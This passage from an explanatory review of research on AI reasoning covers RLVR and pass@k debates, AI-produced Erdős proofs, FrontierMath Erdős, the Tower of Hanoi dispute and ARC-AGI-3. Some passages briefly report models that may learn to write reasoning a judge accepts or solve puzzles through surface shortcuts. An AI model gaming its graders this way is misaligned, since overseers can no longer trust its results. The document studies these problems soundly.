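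Their experiments agree with this. Models that learned to write intermediate steps generalized from short chains to longer ones, both on artificial sequence operations and on the GSM8K word problems, but it was crucial that the text gave the current state explicitly. For example, rewriting the remaining digits after each step would keep the next pair in a familiar position. The pointers that Kang and colleagues added to written searches helped in a similar way.

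*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives a separate theory. It considers a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition. For this model, 7 × 26 is a new kind of problem, but every question in the chain that solves it is of a kind the model trained on. The theory splits the error into two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if everything before it were right. The second comes from earlier mistakes that change the last question.

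The first part is small whenever the last question resembles the training data. The second depends on how later steps change an error. If each step adds an error of 1 and halves the error it receives, the total never exceeds 2. If errors instead pass through unchanged, as in a series of additions, the total after ten steps is 10. If each step multiplies the error it receives by 10, the total after ten steps exceeds a billion. The paper proves that its bound must follow one of these three patterns (bounded, linear or exponential growth), and that without some such stability the second part can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is almost right everywhere.

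Both theories assume that the task is already divided into steps. A fixed rule determines the next step in addition, but the hard part of the proof that joins lemmas A and B is seeing that these two lemmas should be combined. Neither theory explains how a model could learn to see that.

### Which kinds of extrapolation have support

The strongest evidence for extrapolation is for longer chains of familiar steps, but only for modest increases in length. In the controlled pretraining experiments, models trained on problems of up to 14 operations extrapolated to as many as 20, and models trained up to level 17 reached level 20. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from level 10 to level 15. In each case the hardest test was at most one and a half times as long as the longest training problem, whereas going from 10 digits to 40 is a fourfold increase. The theory allows much longer chains, but only if the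 steps stay the same.

The evidence on new combinations is mixed. A random problem with 20 operations almost certainly has a structure that was not in the training data, so a model that solves it is handling a new combination as well as greater length. In the two-operation letter task, however, the model failed on new combinations. Variety in training is a plausible reason for the difference, because the first model was trained on billions of tokens with graphs of many shapes and the second on a handful of patterns, but no experiment has varied it alone.

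Success in a new setting or on a new type of question depended on what the model could already do. Reinforcement learning needed a small amount of earlier exposure to school problems, and the causal questions needed a model of at least 7 billion parameters.

None of these experiments shows a model learning a kind of step that appeared nowhere in its training. The nearest case is the model that had seen no school problems before reinforcement learning, and it failed even though the arithmetic was the same as in the zoo problems.

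## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Researchers can't control an ordinary language model's pretraining data, so they usually study what RLVR adds by checking whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model could not. A common test compares the two models' pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k samples.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test and concluded that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues infer that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models use. On their account, training makes successful reasoning more frequent, but the model loses some solutions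 it used to find occasionally.

### What Yue and colleagues measured

They compared models before and after RLVR in three subjects. For programming and images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
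| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

They drew up to 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC. The curves crossed at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one strong trained model began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model, but the base model still overtook it.

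Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Test problems, k = 1 | Test problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
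| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems in 256 tries than it had at the start. But the results are less uniform than the summary suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, also with 256 tries per problem, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model on the test problems, and all six did so on MATH-500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. A safer reading is that training greatly improved the model's success on single attempts and, at first, hardly changed how many problems it could solve in 256.

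The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one range of LiveCodeBench tasks, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

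Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from R1, and this distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k. A teacher's traces can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only what the model being trained samples. However, R1 was itself produced by reinforcement learning on a base model, so the distillation result can't show whether that training added the abilities R1 passed on. The project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* described a comparison between R1-Zero and its base model as in progress.

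### How two problems make the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on the first from 30% to 90% and lowers it on the second from 1% to 0%. Pass@1, the average of the two rates, rises from 15.5% to 45%.

With 256 samples, the base model is practically certain to solve the first problem and has a 92.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96.2%. The trained model always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@256 is 50%.

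| Samples | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The curves cross between seven and eight samples. The left-hand end might suggest that the trained model has three times the base model's ability, and the right-hand end that it has half.

### Rare or impossible

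The trained model would still be far behind the base model at 256 samples even if it could occasionally solve the second problem. If its success rate on that problem had fallen to 0.1% instead of 0%, its pass@256 would be 61.3%. With 5,000 samples it would reach 99.7%. A crossing at moderate k can therefore mean that training made some solutions rarer without eliminating them.

Showing that the base model lacks an ability is just as hard. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it still has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reports that a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, after reinforcement learning, solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had missed in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120.

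An obvious objection is that even random typing would eventually produce a solution. Yue and colleagues reply on their project page that the size of the probability matters. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, reinforcement learning might find the solution over millions of samples, but at one in 10 billion it almost certainly won't. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the test. A problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 tries has a 99% chance of looking unsolvable at k = 1,024. So by their reasoning, a model might learn through reinforcement learning to solve problems that the test classes as out of reach.

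They also looked at how likely the trained model's traces were under the base model. For a trace of T tokens, they computed the perplexity

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(tokenₜ | everything before it))

which is lower when the base model finds the text less surprising. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 traces from each model, and the trained model's traces were among those that the base model found least surprising. Besides resting on only two problems, this evidence averages over every token. Suppose the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 80%, so that the perplexity is 1.25. If one token instead has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises only to 1.26, although the base model would now almost never write that trace.

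A few such tokens could matter a great deal. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations for the gain by taking one trained model and intervening on its base model on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes what training adds as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". If that is right, the two sides are closer than they seem, because a trace could consist almost entirely of text familiar to the base model and still depend on a choice that the base model almost never makes.

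A solution that appears once in a thousand samples is of little use to someone who needs an answer and can't test the samples. Yue and colleagues accept this and use pass@k to measure the limits of what a model can do, not its practical value. They consider RLVR useful because it makes good answers frequent. Making a one-in-a-thousand success reliable is a large practical gain, though whether it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

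### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would therefore have a 64% chance of finding the right answer to a problem within 1,024 tries, and on average would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Language models don't guess uniformly, but with this many tries per problem, the number of right answers is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

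Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They point out that the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests, and on MATH-500, where many answers are roots or fractions. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves looked similar. Finally, they read the successful traces for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time:

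| Test | Base model: problems with at least one correct trace | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case | 4 of 6 |

These checks show that the base model sometimes reaches answers to hard problems by reasoning. But they cover few AIME problems, and one of the two traces that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains mistakes that cancel out. In that problem, 900 residents all own candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three, and the task is to find how many own all four. The four ownership counts total 2,024. Subtracting 437 + 2 × 234 = 905 leaves 1,119, which is 219 more than the number of residents, so the answer is a third of 219, or 73.

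The printed trace uses this method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds the four counts to get 1,924 and then subtracts 805. Both figures are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1,119 and the answer is still 73. The other printed trace is sound except for one unjustified step.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make this problem the centre of their reply. They count a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If C of G samples have the right answer and D of those also have correct reasoning, the usual estimate of pass@k is

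1 − (G−C choose k) / (G choose k)

and theirs, called CoT-Pass@K, puts D in place of C. Suppose 12 of 1,024 samples have the right answer, but only two of them got there by sound reasoning. Pass@64 is then 54%, whereas CoT-Pass@64 is 12%.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. When they checked only the answers, they confirmed what Yue and colleagues had found. When they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of the problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement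 on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The new measure depends on its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which checked every trace three times. Wen and colleagues report separate results for traces that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and they read some difficult cases themselves. But under the judge's instructions, missing steps and incomplete justification also count as errors, so a base model that solves a problem correctly but tersely may get no credit. If it has only one or two successes in 1,024 samples, a single wrong rejection can change the result for that problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may partly have learned to write reasoning that this judge accepts.

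### Why rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the probability that a trace's reasoning is sound, α the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of samples, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

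unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 30%, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model often reaches right answers through a particular kind of flawed reasoning, that condition can fail and training can reinforce the mistake.

The theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, since it describes how sound reasoning that the model already samples becomes more frequent. If p is zero, there is no sound trace to reinforce. The effect also stops once every sample in a group has the right answer, because GRPO then has no signal for removing flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time after 400 steps, but for a typical question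 about 30% of the right answers still had flawed reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason not to expect sound reasoning in every subject. It tests 40 tasks, mostly puzzles that a program can generate and check. RLVR lowered a measure of how much the reasoning affects the answer in 19 tasks, and a measure of how far the reasoning can be verified in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as RLVR did. The models probably didn't need written reasoning for those tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on AIME.

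### Programming, and longer training

Programming avoids most of the trouble with guessing, but the two groups disagree about the plain pass@k results there. Yue and colleagues again found that the starting model overtakes the trained one at large k. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its distilled starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, using up to 1,024 samples per problem, and the trained model scored clearly higher on most of them. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained by another team from the same starting model, also kept its lead at large k on the latest version. The lead came entirely from problems of medium and high difficulty.

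The starting model in these comparisons had learned from R1's traces, so the results are evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a distilled model, but not that it can extend a raw base model. They are still hard to reconcile with a general rule that RLVR never extends what a model can solve. The mathematics version of Skywork-OR1 showed no clear lead at large k, even when the judge also checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what a reward for right answers could teach it in mathematics.

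The length and variety of training may also matter. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a model by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model had really begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after the longer training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

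In Yue and colleagues' own runs, pass@256 kept falling between steps 150 and 450, which gives no sign that more steps alone would help. But those runs used 2,000 problems from a single subject, so they don't test ProRL's suggestion. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, though the base model still scored higher at large k. The gap also remained when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. On the project page, Yue and colleagues say their work doesn't rule out a different result with larger models and more data.

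### Problems the base model never solves

The clearest evidence for a new ability would be success on problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets. GRPO learns nothing directly from such problems, because every sample in the group is wrong. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this difficulty is worst in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

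Reinforcement learning can still improve performance on such problems indirectly, if what the model learns from easier ones carries over. In their 2025 preprint, Wen and colleagues sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B to each of the 17,000 training questions and classed a question as hard if all 64 were wrong. During training, the share of right answers to the hard questions rose, though more slowly than for the easy ones. The share with sound reasoning rose more slowly still. But 64 failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

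Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used synthetic word problems and controlled everything the model had seen. After reinforcement learning on shorter problems, their small model solved longer ones that it had almost never solved before, even with 128 samples. It had gained an ability in the sense that it had learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains.

In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues listed this kind of training as a promising way past the limits they had found. A model would train on varied problems at the edge of what it can do and gradually combine the skills it learns. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously, saying that current RLVR in the open-source community "rarely" expands what a model can solve. That version fits most of the evidence. Unlike the stricter claim that a trained model can never go beyond its base model, it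 allows for the programming results and for new combinations of known skills.

Outside researchers can't run these comparisons on the leading closed models, because the developers don't release the base models. In the talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier in mid-2025. Most published studies use models with no more than 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning is expensive. These studies don't show what happens when a developer trains a far larger model for far longer, on many subjects at once.

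## What new proofs and unfamiliar puzzles show about extrapolation

Unsolved problems can test a model whose training data is unknown, because the model can't have memorised the answers, though its training data may cover every technique they need. Someone has to check that the problems really are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions.

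### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question from 1946. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. In a grid with unit spacing, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, a large grid has about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give still more pairs, and the best choice for each n gives

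n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The model proved that some arrangements do: for infinitely many n, there are at least n^(1+δ) pairs, with the same δ > 0 each time. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The improvement appears only when n is enormous. If C were 1, the new bound would overtake the old one once log log n passed about 71, when n has more than 10³⁰ digits. A program that placed points and counted pairs would have had little chance of finding the improvement, so the result needed a proof.

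The shrunken grid can be described using Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The different ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares correspond to different ways of combining its Gaussian prime factors. The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in the plane.

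OpenAI says that a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof without an external verifier taking part in the reasoning, special training for mathematics, or a program to search through proof strategies. Mathematicians outside the company checked the finished proof and wrote a companion paper that explains it. A formal version in Lean, the proof checker, came later. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof is 18 pages long and the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

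This is strong evidence that a model with only its own judgement can sometimes complete a long argument without a fatal mistake, but much weaker evidence of how often it can. OpenAI found the proof while testing models on a collection of Erdős problems, and didn't say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or what the model wrote about the others. If the model also produced convincing but false proofs for many of them, the mathematicians who checked its work picked out the success, as an exact check does in repeated sampling.

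### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

A fixed list of problems, with every result reported, avoids this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes such a test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, went through the 652 still open in August 2026 and chose 68 conjectures. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of compute and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

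Here the model could run the external verifier, Lean, on unfinished proofs as it worked. It could also use a computer algebra system and consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate, isolated copy of Lean checked the final submission.

Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved anything. It resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and its other attempts ran out of money. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Epoch then ran Astra again, less systematically and often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five:

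| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

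Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The problem is to find how small the largest member can be in such a set of n numbers. Doubling each time gives a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ, and the previous record was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this fraction can shrink towards zero as n grows, which Erdős had believed was impossible.

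Epoch completed 172 attempts, two to five per conjecture, on 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. If Astra's average chance of success had been even 2% per attempt, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all 172 would fail. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. Astra never solved most of the conjectures, but it solved two of them on every attempt.

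Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a low score here can understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean within the budget. The unit distance proof would probably have failed for this reason, since it is 1.2 million lines long.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. These outside solutions don't count as scores, since nobody controlled the attempts or the cost. But Bloom had fixed the list in August, so the rise from none to 17 can't come from choosing problems after seeing which ones a model could solve.

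### Proof search with Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on the proof checker Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati, whose group trained models on searches of the wrong maze, gives such surrounding software as one straightforward reason the strongest systems succeed. Software can guide and verify a model's output, so the model doesn't have to recognise all of its own mistakes. A proof from such a system is therefore good evidence of what the model and the checker can do together, but weak evidence of what the model could do on its own.

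Adamczewski and Bloom report that a Lean proof-search agent, which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on all 353 Erdős statements in a public library of formal conjectures, resolved nine of them. Because the library splits some problems into parts and variants, the nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled four of those. In one of the other cases, it disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density" and proved it under another. Lean correctly verified both results, but this could not establish which reading Erdős had intended.

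### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. The model produced most of the manuscripts using one fixed procedure, which on average took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

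This time there is a denominator, but it doesn't give a clear success rate. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but families and problems are different units, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A system that picks its own questions can favour ones it is able to answer. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

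Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Others could then see whether those problems were harder than the ones it solved, or in different fields, or whether the model failed on them by chance.

It is less clear whether the model worked alone on these papers than on the unit distance proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI has not published the prompts. It released Lean versions of many proofs, which outsiders can use to check the finished work but not to find out which tools the model had while it was reasoning.

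About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

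The 722 manuscripts have only seventeen known problems, but nobody has checked them all, so the error rate is unknown. Some may stay unchecked for a long time. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, reported that the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had still not been verified. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

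A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code reflects a different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

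### New combinations and new methods

A correct solution to any of these problems is new, but the model may have reached it by combining known steps or by inventing a new kind of step.

The unit distance proof clearly combines existing ideas in a new way. Class field towers and the idea of building point sets from a number system were both in the literature, and the model put them together. Theories of step-by-step generalisation don't explain how it found that combination. Asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem, Bloom gave "a moderated yes", saying it showed that number theory has more to offer such questions than people had suspected. The number theorist Arul Shankar went further, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

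Astra's five solutions vary in difficulty. Its proof for problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is short and elementary. It considers every ordering of the graph's nodes, pairs each ordering with certain edges, and counts the pairs in two ways. If the graph doesn't contain the tree in question, the two counts together limit its number of edges. Double counting is one of the oldest tools in the field, but for more than sixty years nobody had found the right thing to count. For problem 126, the model found three reasonably short proofs that seem to be distinct. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five and says that it will take time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

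Adamczewski and Bloom warn against overstating the novelty of these results. Even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and experts may take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. It therefore matters that Bloom picked problems on which many people had already tried the obvious variations.

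Even when a problem is open, a model's training data may include an unpublished idea or partial result that the developer doesn't know about. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Outsiders have no good way to settle such a dispute without the training data and the raw reasoning traces.

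In November, Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, announced the most ambitious claim so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Claude. According to 72news.ru, researchers have since verified it, though the site doesn't say how. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people had created. Nearly every human proof does too, so her remark doesn't distinguish the model's work from a mathematician's. It does apply to all the well-documented cases, in which models combined existing mathematics in ways that nobody had managed before. No one has yet identified a result that required a model to create a new branch of mathematics.

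### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence against reasoning models came from puzzles with familiar rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others were about crossing a river, swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

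On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write shorter traces, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Critics raised two objections, most prominently in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The first is that the full answer can be too long for the models to write. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the list has 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk list would need over 300,000 tokens, and the models' limit was 64,000. This explains failure on the tallest towers but not at 10 disks, where the list would take about 10,000 tokens, unless the models cut long, repetitive answers short.

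The second objection is decisive for some cases of the river puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet every answer to these cases was scored as a failure.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. When the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, the collapse disappeared, and the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves a few at a time. That collapse therefore seems to have been real, at least for models of that period.

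OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called Apple's results "wrong" in his interview with Quanta Magazine. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his claim still needs testing. It is plausible, since GPT-5 could already keep a correct running total over about two thousand additions. Kambhampati agrees that newer models get further, but he thinks they have the same kind of limit, an "inference horizon" that training has extended unevenly. If he is right, a current model should still fail on a tall enough tower, even one whose solution fits within its output limit.

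The Tower of Hanoi tests only one kind of extrapolation, which is applying a known procedure for more steps. Its solution is in many textbooks, and a taller tower repeats the same steps more often. A collapse at eight disks shows that a model doesn't apply the procedure reliably for long. The same model could still find a new combination of ideas in an 18-page proof, which has far fewer steps than a 15-disk tower has moves.

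### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests almost the opposite ability. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win.

Scores rose quickly in the foundation's own tests. The best leading model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 was released. In September, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the foundation uses the standard one to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

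The two September scores come from the same model, so the 37-point difference must come from the software around it. Managing the context affects what information is still available to the model after many moves. Much of the apparent failure to understand the games may therefore have come from losing track of them. Explicit pointers to earlier states fixed the same weakness in written searches.

A model playing these games also gets an external signal during the attempt. The game responds to every action, so a wrong guess about the rules soon leads to a result the model didn't predict. The model can see what happened but still has to work out which of its beliefs was wrong.

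High scores on the foundation's hidden games are good evidence that a model can handle specific rules it has not seen before, but weaker evidence that the kind of task is new to it. Developers knew the benchmark's format from March and could have trained on their own games in the same style. Whether OpenAI did so is not public, and a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months does not show whether it did.

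A correct answer to a puzzle can also come from the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute studied an earlier type of puzzle, in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. They asked models for the rule as well as the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that models can do very well by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape in every example is also blue. A model that keeps the blue shape will match all the examples, and it will pass the test too if the largest shape there is blue again.

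The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, so the study can't show exactly how often models relied on shortcuts. Accuracy alone can't show this either. A direct test would keep the rule but break the coincidence that a shortcut depends on, for instance by making the largest shape red. The interactive games do some of this automatically, because a shortcut that works in one position may fail a few moves later. But they reward any rule that wins, even one the designer didn't intend.
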